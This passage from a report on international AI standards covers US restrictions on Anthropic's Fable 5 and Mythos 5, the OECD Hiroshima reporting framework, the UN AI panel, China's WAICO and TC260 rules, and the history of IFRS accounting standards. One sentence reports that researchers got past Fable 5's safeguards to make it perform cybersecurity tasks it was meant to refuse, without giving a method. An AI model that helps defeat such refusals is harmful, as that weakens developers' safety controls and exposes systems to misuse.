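The pressure has limits, especially for frontier AI. The agreement covers goods, such as a lift or medical device that contains AI. A model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, and the WTO's agreement on services requires much less of governments on standards. The EU could also argue that ISO/IEC 42001 is inappropriate for protecting fundamental rights, which is close to the reason it gave for not adopting the standard. Enforcement is also weak. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a country that loses a case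 can often block the result by appealing. For now, trade law is most useful to officials who already want to follow an international standard and need an argument for doing so.

### American controls without a published standard

In 2026 the United States government restricted frontier models without citing any public standard. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to create a voluntary framework for testing models before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that a group led by the National Security Agency was to write the framework, and that developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days. The order expressly avoids creating a licence requirement. According to Just Security, it had little choice, because it cites no statute that would allow such a requirement and the courts would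 soon have blocked one.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

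The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do the same tasks and that defenders did them routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A White House official said anonymously that export controls had been a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate. Outsiders cannot tell whether the two sides disagreed about the facts or about how much risk was acceptable, because the government published neither its test nor its limit.

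The legal instrument was an unpublished letter. It required an export licence before any foreign person could use the models and reportedly relied on rules about military-intelligence use, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted some trusted partners. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July with extra safeguards, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. None of this appeared in the Federal Register, where the government normally publishes its rules.

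OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The restricted release lasted two weeks.

Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Think tanks on the left and right share this view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the order as the start of involuntary licensing, and cited the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finished its framework in early August but declined to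 publish it.

"Licensing" is a fair description of the effect, since two leading developers could not release a model freely until officials were satisfied. But in an ordinary licensing system, applicants know what to submit and how long a decision will take. Here a developer cannot find out in advance which capability would trigger a restriction, and a rival cannot learn from the terms Anthropic accepted. The government's defenders can reasonably say that publishing the details of a cyber test might help attackers. De Mooy accepts that some secrecy is necessary, but notes that the United States has long published thresholds in its export rules, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its methods secret.

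With a public standard for testing cyber capabilities, Anthropic could have shown in June how Fable 5 scored against models already on sale, and the Commerce Department would have had to explain why the score justified a shutdown. The secrecy may also affect tests abroad. Conner leaves open whether the framework stops developers from sharing their models with other governments. If it does, the British institute could lose its early access to American models, and much of its influence over testing methods depends on that access.

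## What part do the OECD, the United Nations and China's new organisation play?

Governments also discuss AI in organisations that cover many other subjects. In July 2026, China launched an organisation that covers only AI, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). None of the bodies in this table has written a test for frontier AI or set a limit on its risks.

| Body | What it can issue | Who belongs | Who follows it |
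|---|---|---|---|
| OECD and G7 | Recommendations, a code of conduct and a reporting questionnaire, all voluntary | Mostly rich countries | Some companies report, and several governments borrow the OECD's definitions |
| UN scientific panel | Reports on existing research | 40 experts | No institute or standards organisation is known to |
| UN global dialogue | A summary of the discussion | All UN members | The same |
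| WAICO | Decisions of a council of governments | 38 founding signatories | Nobody yet |

ITU, a UN agency that does publish standards, works separately from the panel and the dialogue.

### The OECD and the Hiroshima code

The OECD's main text on AI is a 2019 recommendation, which it revised in 2024. Its principles are general and not binding. Its definition of an AI system is the part other bodies have copied most. The EU's AI Act follows that definition closely, and NIST adapted it for its risk framework.

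The G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, wrote the code of conduct in 2023 under Japan's presidency and named the process after Hiroshima. The code lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as looking for risks before release and publishing a model's limitations. The tenth is to help develop international technical standards and adopt them where appropriate. The code therefore directs developers to bodies like ISO and does not compete with them.

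In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether organisations applied the code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries and opened it to everyone on 7 February 2025. An organisation describes how it manages risk, and the OECD publishes the answers in full under that organisation's name.

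Participation in the OECD's Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework has been modest. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced a first batch of reports from 19 organisations. Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, said in Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* that 25 companies published a report over the first year. More than 50 had pledged to report by May 2026, according to IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). But the early reports came from some of the most important frontier AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

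The OECD reviewed the reports in September 2025. WAM's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) summarises the findings. Many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing (red teaming). Large technology firms were generally ahead, particularly in assessing risks to society. Few other organisations used watermarks or similar tools to show where content came from.

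These findings rely on what companies say about themselves, and the companies chose to take part, so the review probably makes the industry look more careful than it is. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that being listed by the OECD is neither an endorsement nor a certification, and the OECD warns that taking part does not mean a company complies with any other framework. A company that departs from its Hiroshima report risks only embarrassment, whereas California's SB 53 provides for fines.

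In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of its reporting framework, with more multiple-choice questions and separate questions for companies that build models, build applications or use AI. The OECD wants more small firms to take part. The changes should bring in more reports and make them easier to compare, though a growing share will come from companies that have never trained a frontier model. The next review will cover reports received by 1 September 2026, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

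The code contains no test method, so an evaluator could not use it to test a model. The institutes and SC 42 can use the reports as evidence, however. A committee drafting a standard on risk management, for example, could read them to see what developers say they already do. The OECD can pass the reports on to SC 42 because it is one of SC 42's liaison organisations.

### The UN panel and the global dialogue

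The UN General Assembly (2025) set the terms for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in resolution 79/325, adopted on 26 August 2025. The Panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. Each year they publish a report summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The Assembly asked for this report to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Dialogue is a meeting where governments and others discuss AI governance, and it ends with a summary by the co-chairs. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

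The panel and the dialogue had both started work by late 2026. The UN General Assembly appointed the panel in February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, the Associated Press reported. The dialogue held its first session in July, and the next is due in New York in 2027.

Neither the panel nor the dialogue writes technical standards, and the resolution gives neither the means to do so. The panel does no testing of its own, and its 40 scientists, who have other jobs, could not maintain a test protocol that needs revising every few months. The dialogue has no drafting committees and no procedure for voting on a technical text. Governments had already given that job to standards organisations, calling on them in the Global Digital Compact of 2024 to work together on compatible AI standards.

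Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes scathingly that little of substance has happened at the UN on regulating AI, that these bodies cannot produce binding law, and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. He is right about their legal powers, but the panel could still influence standards without any. If it concluded that a certain kind of test predicts real-world harm poorly, a drafter in SC 42 would find it hard to defend that test, especially to countries that have no institute of their own to ask. The panel would have to discuss test methods in detail, though, and its remit is so broad that it may have little room for them.

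### What WAICO's founding agreement says about standards

China proposed WAICO in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organisation has its headquarters. Eight more, including Iran, Viet Nam and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, according to EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members.

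China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it and that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect. Russia's government accepted it later in November. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date the agreement comes into force, but this may be only the date of the Russian decree.

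Article 3 of the agreement lists WAICO's functions. According to Magliveras's account of the text, one is to "align and coordinate AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards". The same clause mentions building policy consensus, making systems work together and sharing good practice. WAICO could align standards without writing any, by persuading its members to adopt the same ISO standard or the same Chinese one.

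Members have described the function slightly differently. Russia's government spoke of making technical standards more consistent, and a deputy prime minister hoped that membership would help Russian products sell abroad, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026). Kazakhstan cited common approaches to governance, standardisation and safe development, according to Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. China has put less weight on standards. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) says that WAICO will promote cooperation and global governance and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but does not mention standards.

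WAICO has two organs, a council of member states and a secretariat, and the council can create more. The council needs two-thirds of members for a quorum. It tries to decide by consensus and, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those voting. If all 38 signatories ratified, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes could then carry a decision. Magliveras thinks the organisation might one day produce binding rules without a new treaty, but that looks unlikely for now. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026), a Xinhua report on the organisation's plans, describes it as a platform for exchange and cooperation that will not place unnecessary constraints on members' AI development. Governments that joined on that understanding would probably resist a compulsory safety test.

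WAICO has one formal advantage over the Network, because any state can apply to join, subject to the council's approval. This brings it closer to the World Trade Organization's principles for international standards. But those principles also require public notice and comment, and the agreement's known provisions include no such procedure for technical texts.

Kenya is the only country known to have joined both WAICO and the Network. This shows that countries do not have to choose between them, and according to the Xinhua report, WAICO members remain free to work with others. Because the Network's testing guide is public, Kenya could ask other WAICO members to use it. But the proposal would need support from members whose governments have no institute and little experience of testing frontier models.

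### China's case, and its own standards

China argues that a few rich countries are writing the rules for a technology that will affect everyone. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Government of China submitted to a UN commission in *Contribution by China* (2025), calls for open and fair governance, more representation of developing countries, and an international AI body within the UN framework. At the launch of WAICO, President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as a response to the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

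This argument has considerable merit, since the Network has one African member and no Latin American one, and poorer countries often abstain in ISO. China is also offering benefits in return for joining. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training and seminar places over five years, along with cooperation centres for groups such as ASEAN and the African Union. The timing also helped, because the American government had cut foreign users off from two of Anthropic's models a month before the signing, and Xi used his speech to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. But an organisation that one country proposed, hosts and leads is not a neutral place to settle standards either, and the United States would object to it for much the same reasons China objects to American dominance.

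China writes detailed domestic standards through TC260, a cybersecurity committee. Its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) sets numerical thresholds, which international committees avoid. A company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk, and when testers try a sample of at least 1,000, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a second set of questions that it should not answer. The company must also show that the model does not refuse too many harmless questions.

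This document became the basis of a national standard, GB/T 45654, in 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but companies must register public chatbots with the Chinese authorities, who expect an assessment similar to the one it describes. It therefore directly affects which models reach the market, something no SC 42 text has done.

The pass marks would be hard for other countries to adopt, because the first group of risks covers content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the political system. The pass marks also barely address the dangers that most worry the Network's members. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* does address these, and its second version, from September 2025, discusses the misuse of AI to make weapons and the loss of human control. However, the framework is general guidance and has no pass marks.

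China's counterpart to a national institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese researchers launched in Paris in February 2025. It brings together existing organisations, such as Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a government think tank, and represents them abroad. It isn't a single laboratory with its own testing programme like the British institute, so a foreign institute that wanted to compare test results with China would probably have to work with one of its members.

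### The American position

*America's AI Action Plan* (2025) sets out White House policy under the heading of countering Chinese influence in international bodies. It names the UN, the OECD, the G7 and ITU among the organisations that have proposed rules for AI. It says too many of these efforts favour burdensome regulation or vague "codes of conduct", or have come under the influence of Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan tells the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in diplomatic and standards bodies to promote innovation and American values, and does not recommend leaving these bodies.

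The administration has been blunter about the UN. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Five months later, the United States voted against the scientific panel.

The administration's case against central control is reasonable, because a UN agency that had to approve frontier models would need agreement among governments with opposite ideas about what a model may say, and it would probably be slow. The objection is much weaker against the existing bodies. The panel cannot control anything, and American experts can challenge its conclusions in public. By voting against the panel, the United States gave up some influence over how other countries use the panel's reports.

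American companies have not always followed their government's lead. Most of the best-known developers that report under the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct are American. They may see a voluntary report as an easy way to show customers and foreign regulators that they take safety seriously. Microsoft's Amanda Craig said the framework could streamline reporting and help organisations agree on what to disclose.

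### What it is worth that both countries sit in SC 42

The United States and China both say they want to shape international standards, and both still work through ISO and IEC. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 names ISO, IEC and ITU as places to develop AI standards. Both countries sent delegations to SC 42's plenary in April 2026, but the Network has no Chinese member and WAICO has no American one.

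WAICO could change the balance in the committee if its members joined SC 42 and voted together. If all 45 participating members voted on a draft and nobody else did, 12 votes against would defeat it at the enquiry stage, while approval would take 34. A bloc would therefore need far fewer votes to stop an American text than to pass a Chinese one. But such a bloc would be hard to organise, because national standards bodies cast the votes, not foreign ministries, and they must give technical reasons for voting against. Many WAICO members also have close ties elsewhere. Going by the list in 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* and the later signatures, seven of Singapore's South-East Asian neighbours have signed the agreement, and Singapore has been training the same region in how to use SC 42's standards.

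The main benefit of sharing a committee is a common technical language. If SC 42 approves Singapore's proposed standard on testing text generators, a Chinese and an American developer could describe in the same terms how they chose their prompts and who graded the answers. A buyer in Nairobi or Jakarta could then check whether two safety scores came from comparable tests. Unlike TC260's rules for chatbots in China, however, the proposal sets neither the number of prompts nor a pass mark. If the Chinese delegation proposed TC260's figures, the other members would first have to agree on which answers count as unacceptable, and they would not agree on political content.

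## How did one set of international accounting standards spread across most of the world?

An international standard setter has replaced national ones more fully in accounting than in any other field. Fifty years ago, companies drew up their accounts under their own country's rules. More than 140 countries and territories now require listed companies to use one set of standards, the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). A private body in London, the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), writes them. The first international standards appeared in 1975, but most of the large economies that use them began requiring them only in 2005 or later.

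### One company, two results

In October 1993 Daimler-Benz, the maker of Mercedes cars, became the first German company to list its shares on the New York Stock Exchange. To qualify, it had to restate its results under American accounting rules (US GAAP). For the first half of 1993, its German accounts showed a small profit, while the American version showed a loss of DM 949 million, according to The Independent (1993). For the full year, it made a profit of DM 615 million under German rules but lost DM 1.84 billion under American rules, or $1.08 billion according to the Los Angeles Times' *Daimler-Benz Reports Worst Performance Since WWII* (1994). Management still proposed a dividend of DM 8 a share in the company's *Annual Report 1993*.

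Both sets of figures were lawful. The largest difference was in provisions, the sums a company sets aside for costs it expects later. Suppose a manufacturer earns 100 in a good year and expects warranty claims of 10. German rules let it set aside 40 out of caution and report a profit of 60. If it earned nothing the next year, it could release the 30 it had not needed and report a profit of 30. American rules would have allowed a provision of only 10, so it would have reported a profit of 90 and then zero. The German approach suited lenders, who like a company to keep something in reserve, better than shareholders, who want to know at once when business turns bad so they can decide whether to sell.

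The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, would not accept the German accounts on their own. SEC chairman Breeden (1993) said in his speech announcing the deal, *The Listing of Shares of Daimler-Benz in the U.S. Securities Market*, that German rules had many strengths but did not give investors enough information to compare companies across dozens of countries. The SEC let Daimler-Benz leave out some figures for earlier years. It could insist on the rest because American public markets had raised at least as much money in 1992 as all other markets combined.

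Other foreign companies that wanted American investors had to prepare a second set of figures. Investors had to study the details of each country's rules before they could compare two companies, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Why global accounting standards*.

### A committee without power

Accountants had been working on the problem for twenty years by then. In June 1973 professional bodies from ten countries, including Britain, the United States, West Germany and Japan, founded the International Accounting Standards Committee (IASC) in London. The bodies promised to promote its standards in their own countries. But in most countries a government or national board set the accounting rules, and the professional bodies could not overrule it.

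The committee got agreement largely by permitting several methods for the same thing. Its 1975 standard on inventories, for example, let a shop assume that it sold either its oldest stock first or its newest stock first, a method called "last in, first out" (LIFO). A shop that bought one item for 10 and later an identical one for 14, then sold one of them for 20, would report a profit of 10 under the first assumption and 6 under LIFO. Two shops could therefore follow the standard and report different profits on the same sale.

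In 1993 the committee finished revising ten standards to remove some of these choices. It had proposed to abolish LIFO, but too few members agreed, so the method remained a permitted alternative. Some countries without their own standard setter were already using the international standards, and some multinationals had adopted them by choice, but no large stock market regulator required them.

### The bargain with securities regulators

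Securities regulators, who work together in the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), decide which accounts a foreign company may use to sell shares in their markets. Their approval could therefore give companies a practical reason to adopt the committee's standards.

IOSCO and the IASC agreed in 1995 that the IASC would complete a set of core standards broad enough to cover the main items in a multinational's accounts. According to the SEC, IOSCO would comment on the drafts and then consider whether its members should accept the finished set for cross-border listings. IOSCO did not promise to approve the standards. The IASC agreed on the last major part, a standard on financial instruments, in 1998.

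After assessing 30 standards, IOSCO recommended in *A Resolution on IASC Standards* (May 2000) that its members let foreign companies use them, but it allowed each regulator to add conditions. A regulator could ask for extra disclosure or for a reconciliation, a table that shows how profit would change under national rules. Bryan Carsberg, the IASC's secretary general, acknowledged that a regulator could also insist on one method where the standards still offered a choice.

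The resolution did not change any country's law. According to Accountancy Age's *On restructuring IASC*, all of IOSCO's major members except the United States and Canada already accepted the standards for cross-border listings without conditions. The SEC supported the resolution but still required a reconciliation. Even so, the endorsement from the regulators' own organisation made it much easier for a government to propose the standards as law.

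### A new board and a European law

The committee's members worked part-time, and most represented national accountancy bodies. While finishing the core standards, the committee was also negotiating over its replacement. The SEC wanted a small board of independent experts, similar to the American one, while the European Commission preferred a body that represented different countries. The American model largely prevailed, and on 1 April 2001 the IASB took over with 14 members, most of them full-time. Its first chairman was David Tweedie, who had led the British standard setter.

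The new board took on all the existing standards and began to issue its own under the name IFRS, which now covers both sets. The IFRS Foundation owns the standards, and its trustees appoint the board's members. Countries have no vote on a standard, although the trustees try to keep a geographical balance. The board discusses its projects in public and consults on every proposal. According to the foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its money comes from governments, companies, audit firms and its own earnings. These arrangements gave the board no power to make companies follow its standards.

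The European Union gave the international standards legal force. From 2005, Regulation 1606/2002 required about 7,000 companies listed on EU stock exchanges to use them in their consolidated accounts, which cover a parent company and its subsidiaries together. Member states could extend the requirement to unlisted companies. The EU could have written its own standards, but that would have taken years, and large European companies were already turning to American rules to reach American investors.

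Australia, Hong Kong and South Africa also switched in 2005, New Zealand in 2007, Brazil in 2010 and South Korea in 2011. Canada also switched in 2011, when it made IFRS part of its own rules for listed companies, according to Deloitte's *Foreign Private Issuers & Foreign Businesses*.

### How many countries use the standards?

The IFRS Foundation publishes a profile of each country or territory's accounting rules and bases its count on these profiles. It counts a country or territory as requiring IFRS if all or most of its listed companies and financial institutions must use the standards.

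| Date | Profiles | Jurisdictions that require IFRS | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 122 | 101 | 83% |
| About 2014 | 138 | 114 | 83% |
| 2018 | 166 | 144 | 87% |
| 2026 | 170 | More than 140 | At least 82% |

The 2013 figures are from IAS Plus' *41 additional jurisdiction profiles added on the use of IFRS* (2013), and the later ones are from the IFRS Foundation. The share has hardly changed since 2013, so the total grew mostly because the foundation wrote more profiles. The big change came before 2013. Around 2014, the foundation said that 15 years earlier very few jurisdictions had even permitted IFRS.

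The IFRS Foundation's *Use of IFRS Standards by jurisdiction* profiles 170 jurisdictions, including the United States and China, which do not require IFRS for their own companies. The number of profiles is therefore not the number of users, though people sometimes quote it that way. In the IFRS Foundation's *Use of IFRS Standards around the world* (2018), the jurisdictions that required IFRS made up 87 percent of those profiled but only 47 percent of the world economy. The United States, China, Japan and India were not among them. China bases its national standards closely on IFRS, and Japan lets companies choose IFRS, so the standards have more influence than the 47 percent figure suggests.

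### Endorsement and carve-outs

Governments that adopt IFRS keep some law-making power rather than handing it all to a private board. They differ in how they adopt each new standard.

| Jurisdiction | How it uses IFRS | How far its rules can differ |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Endorses each standard separately | It can delay a standard or leave part of it out |
| Australia, Hong Kong, New Zealand, South Korea | Issue them almost word for word as national standards | Very little in practice |
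| Myanmar and Venezuela, as of 2020 | Required an older edition | Newer standards did not apply |
| Japan | Lets companies choose IFRS | Many companies use Japanese rules |
| United States | Accepts IFRS from foreign companies only | American companies use US GAAP |

In the EU, a standard has no legal force until the Commission adopts it by regulation. An advisory group of accounting experts, EFRAG, first recommends whether to accept it. Representatives of the member states then vote, and the European Parliament and the Council can object. The standard must give a true and fair view of a company, provide useful information and serve the European public good. The last test allows political objections. For example, a finance minister could argue that a standard would harm European banks even if it produced accurate accounts.

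The Commission adopted most of the existing standards in 2003 but held back the two on financial instruments because banks, particularly French ones, objected to them. In 2004 it adopted the more contested of the two, IAS 39, but left out two parts, known as carve-outs. One part let companies choose to value almost any financial instrument at its market price. The IASB narrowed that option the following year, and the EU restored it. The other part limited how banks could account for hedges, the contracts that protect them against changes in interest rates.

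The second carve-out remained, but IFRS Foundation's *Who uses IFRS Standards* (2020) reports that it affected fewer than two dozen banks out of 8,000 companies using IFRS on Europe's regulated markets. In 2013, IAS Plus likewise described national modifications as rare and mostly temporary. A carve-out can still matter more than these numbers suggest, because it shows the IASB that a large user is willing to depart from IFRS, a threat the EU used effectively in 2008.

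### The American exception

The SEC has had the legal power to set accounting rules for listed companies since the 1930s, but it leaves most of the work to a private body. Since 1973 that body has been the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US GAAP. The SEC treats FASB's standards as authoritative but can overrule them. Adopting IFRS would therefore have meant giving up a working national system that American regulators controlled.

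FASB and the IASB tried to bring their standards together instead. They met in Norwalk, Connecticut, in September 2002 and promised in *The Norwalk Agreement* (2002) to make their existing standards "fully compatible as soon as is practicable" and to coordinate future work. According to the Journal of Accountancy, most people understood this to mean that a company following US GAAP would also comply with IFRS, though the two sets would not be identical.

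The agreement helped foreign companies first. In 2007 the SEC stopped requiring those that used IFRS to reconcile their accounts to American rules, so a company in Daimler-Benz's old position would no longer need a second profit figure. The SEC's *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements* limits this exemption to IFRS as issued by the IASB, so a bank that used the European carve-out would not qualify. This condition gives companies with American investors a reason to oppose local changes to the standards.

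Many accountants expected American companies to adopt the standards next. According to World Accounting Report, the SEC was considering whether to let them use IFRS, and in 2008 it published a plan that could have made the standards compulsory from 2014. Then regulators turned their attention to the financial crisis, and the two boards struggled to agree on several large projects.

In their final report, published in July 2012, SEC staff said they had found little support for making the IASB's standards authoritative in the United States. Switching would be expensive, especially for smaller companies, and IFRS gave little guidance for some industries. The staff also worried that the IASB depended on money from large accounting firms. Another obstacle was tax. American law lets a company use LIFO, a method of valuing inventory, on its tax return only if it also uses LIFO in its accounts. LIFO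 lowers taxable profit when prices are rising, but the IASB had banned it in 2003, so many American companies would have faced higher tax bills if they switched. IASB staff replied that none of the obstacles was insurmountable, but the SEC staff's report made no recommendation and the SEC never made a decision.

Convergence had some lasting results. In 2014 the boards issued nearly identical standards on revenue, which affect almost every company. But they ended up with different rules on leases and on losses from bad loans, and have since mostly worked separately.

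The concession to foreign companies is less secure than it looked. Cooley's *SEC Chair Atkins Urges IFRS Foundation to Forego ISSB Support* points out that when the SEC dropped the reconciliation requirement in 2007, it gave weight to the IASB's independence and to its foundation's ability to obtain stable funding. In September 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that it might have to review the decision if the IASB did not receive "full, stable funding", according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC May Reconsider Foreign Companies' Use of Global Accounting Standards in US* (2025). He was unhappy that the foundation also supports a sustainability reporting board. ESG Today's *SEC Chair Warns IFRS Foundation Over Support for International Sustainability Standards Board* reports the foundation's answer that the two boards are funded separately.

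Atkins had identified a real weakness in the IFRS Foundation's funding. The foundation relies heavily on voluntary contributions, while FASB receives fees from listed companies under federal law, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies' Accounting Flexibility*. But a renewed reconciliation would mainly punish foreign companies, which do not control how the foundation raises money. The SEC may also reduce the number of companies that can use IFRS by changing which ones count as foreign. Its 2026 agenda included a proposal on that definition, planned for October, according to Mondaq's *Recent SEC Updates Affecting Foreign Private Issuers* (2026). A company that lost its foreign status would have to use US GAAP.

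### October 2008

During the financial crisis, European governments wanted the IASB to relax a rule on fair value, which roughly means the current market price. For many of the securities they traded, banks had to report the fair value and count any fall as a loss. By the autumn of 2008 some of these securities had almost no buyers, and prices had collapsed. American rules allowed a bank, in rare circumstances, to move such a security into a category that was not valued at market prices. IFRS did not, and European banks complained that this put them at a disadvantage.

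The European Commission threatened to drop the rule from the standards used in Europe. Tweedie told a British parliamentary committee that the demand "came out of nowhere", with "a blunt threat to blow the organization away", Compliance Week reported. According to The Accountant, people in the profession feared that giving in would destroy the IASB's credibility, and that refusing would lead Europe to write its own standards and perhaps end the whole project.

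The IASB gave in. On 13 October it issued the change without the usual public consultation and backdated it to 1 July, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Reclassification of Financial Assets (Amendments to IAS 39 and IFRS 7)* (2008). Suppose a bank held a bond worth 95 on 1 July and 70 at the end of September. Under the old rule, it would have reported a loss of 25. It could now move the bond to the new category as of 1 July, keep it in the accounts at about 95, and report no further loss unless it expected the borrower not to pay.

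The EU adopted the change within three days, according to IAS Plus' *EC endorses IAS 39 reclassification amendment* (2008), although endorsement normally takes months. The Commission then asked for more changes and said, in a declaration published in IAS Plus' *EC Declaration on IAS 39 and IFRS 7* (2008), that it would propose further amendments that month "by all legal means if necessary".

Tweedie considered resigning after the fair value change. In Accountancy Age's *Tweedie nearly quit after fair value change* (2008), he defended the change, arguing that another European carve-out would have wrecked the effort to bring the United States in. He told The Accountant that the board would not have made the change without the crisis, and that the problem arose because the two sets of standards still differed.

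The change itself was easier to defend than the way the IASB made it. It brought IFRS closer to American practice, and one could reasonably argue that prices in a frozen market are a poor guide to what a bond will eventually pay. But the board existed to set rules independently and after consultation, and its largest user had made it abandon both within days. At a roundtable that November, one participant called public comment periods necessary for good standards and supported a proposal for a new monitoring group (IFRS Foundation, 2008).

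The foundation created this group, the Monitoring Board, in January 2009. Its first members included the SEC, the European Commission, Japan's financial regulator and representatives of IOSCO. It approves trustees' appointments and checks that they do their job, but it does not vote on standards. Officials who disliked a standard now had a formal place to object, and they had to do it in front of officials from other countries. But the board did not remove the source of the pressure, because the EU can still refuse to endorse a standard and a private foundation cannot take that right away.

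### What did adoption change?

Supporters of IFRS expected comparable accounts to make investors more willing to buy foreign shares. Researchers often test this by measuring liquidity, or how easily investors can trade a share without moving its price. A dealer who suspects that a trader knows more about a company will set a wide gap between buying and selling prices. Better accounts should reduce that suspicion and narrow the gap.

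*Mandatory IFRS Reporting around the World* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2008) examined companies in 26 countries and found that liquidity rose on average around the time IFRS became compulsory. It found a fall in companies' cost of capital only when it allowed for effects before the official start date. The benefits occurred only in countries with strong legal enforcement where companies already had reasons to be open with investors.

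That pattern raised the possibility that something other than the standards was responsible. Several European countries had begun to check company accounts more strictly just as they introduced IFRS. In *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013) separated these countries from the rest and found that the gains in liquidity were concentrated in five EU countries that had made substantial changes to enforcement when they adopted IFRS. Countries that adopted IFRS without such changes saw little benefit, even if their legal systems were already strong. Companies that came under stricter enforcement without switching to IFRS at the same time had gains of a similar size.

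The last comparison is the most persuasive, because the benefit appeared without the change of standards. But Barth and Israeli (2013), replying in the same journal with *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, thought the evidence suggested that both the standards and the enforcement had contributed. This is hard to rule out, since the five countries changed both at once. Bonsall, Muller and Yu (2024), in *The Liquidity Effects of IFRS Adoption*, also note that the cause could be enforcement, IFRS or something else that nobody measured.

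The studies give good reason to doubt that adopting the text alone did much for investors. One country's regulator may examine hundreds of annual reports a year and order corrections, while another's may rarely open one, yet companies in both countries can state that they comply with IFRS. Adoption can still save money even if it doesn't make shares easier to trade, because a multinational can use one set of rules for all its subsidiaries and a small country doesn't have to write its own standards.

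### The sustainability board

In November 2021, at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, the IFRS Foundation announced a second board, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). Its standards set out what companies should disclose to investors about climate change and other sustainability risks. Until then, companies had a choice of voluntary frameworks from several organisations, and many used more than one.

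The foundation absorbed some of these organisations instead of competing with them. In 2022 it took over the Climate Disclosure Standards Board and the Value Reporting Foundation, which owned the popular SASB industry standards. It later took on the monitoring work of the TCFD, a task force on climate reporting whose recommendations were already in several governments' rules. The new standards draw on both SASB and the TCFD, so companies that had used either did not have to start again. The Global Reporting Initiative, whose standards cover a company's effects on society as well as on its investors, stayed independent.

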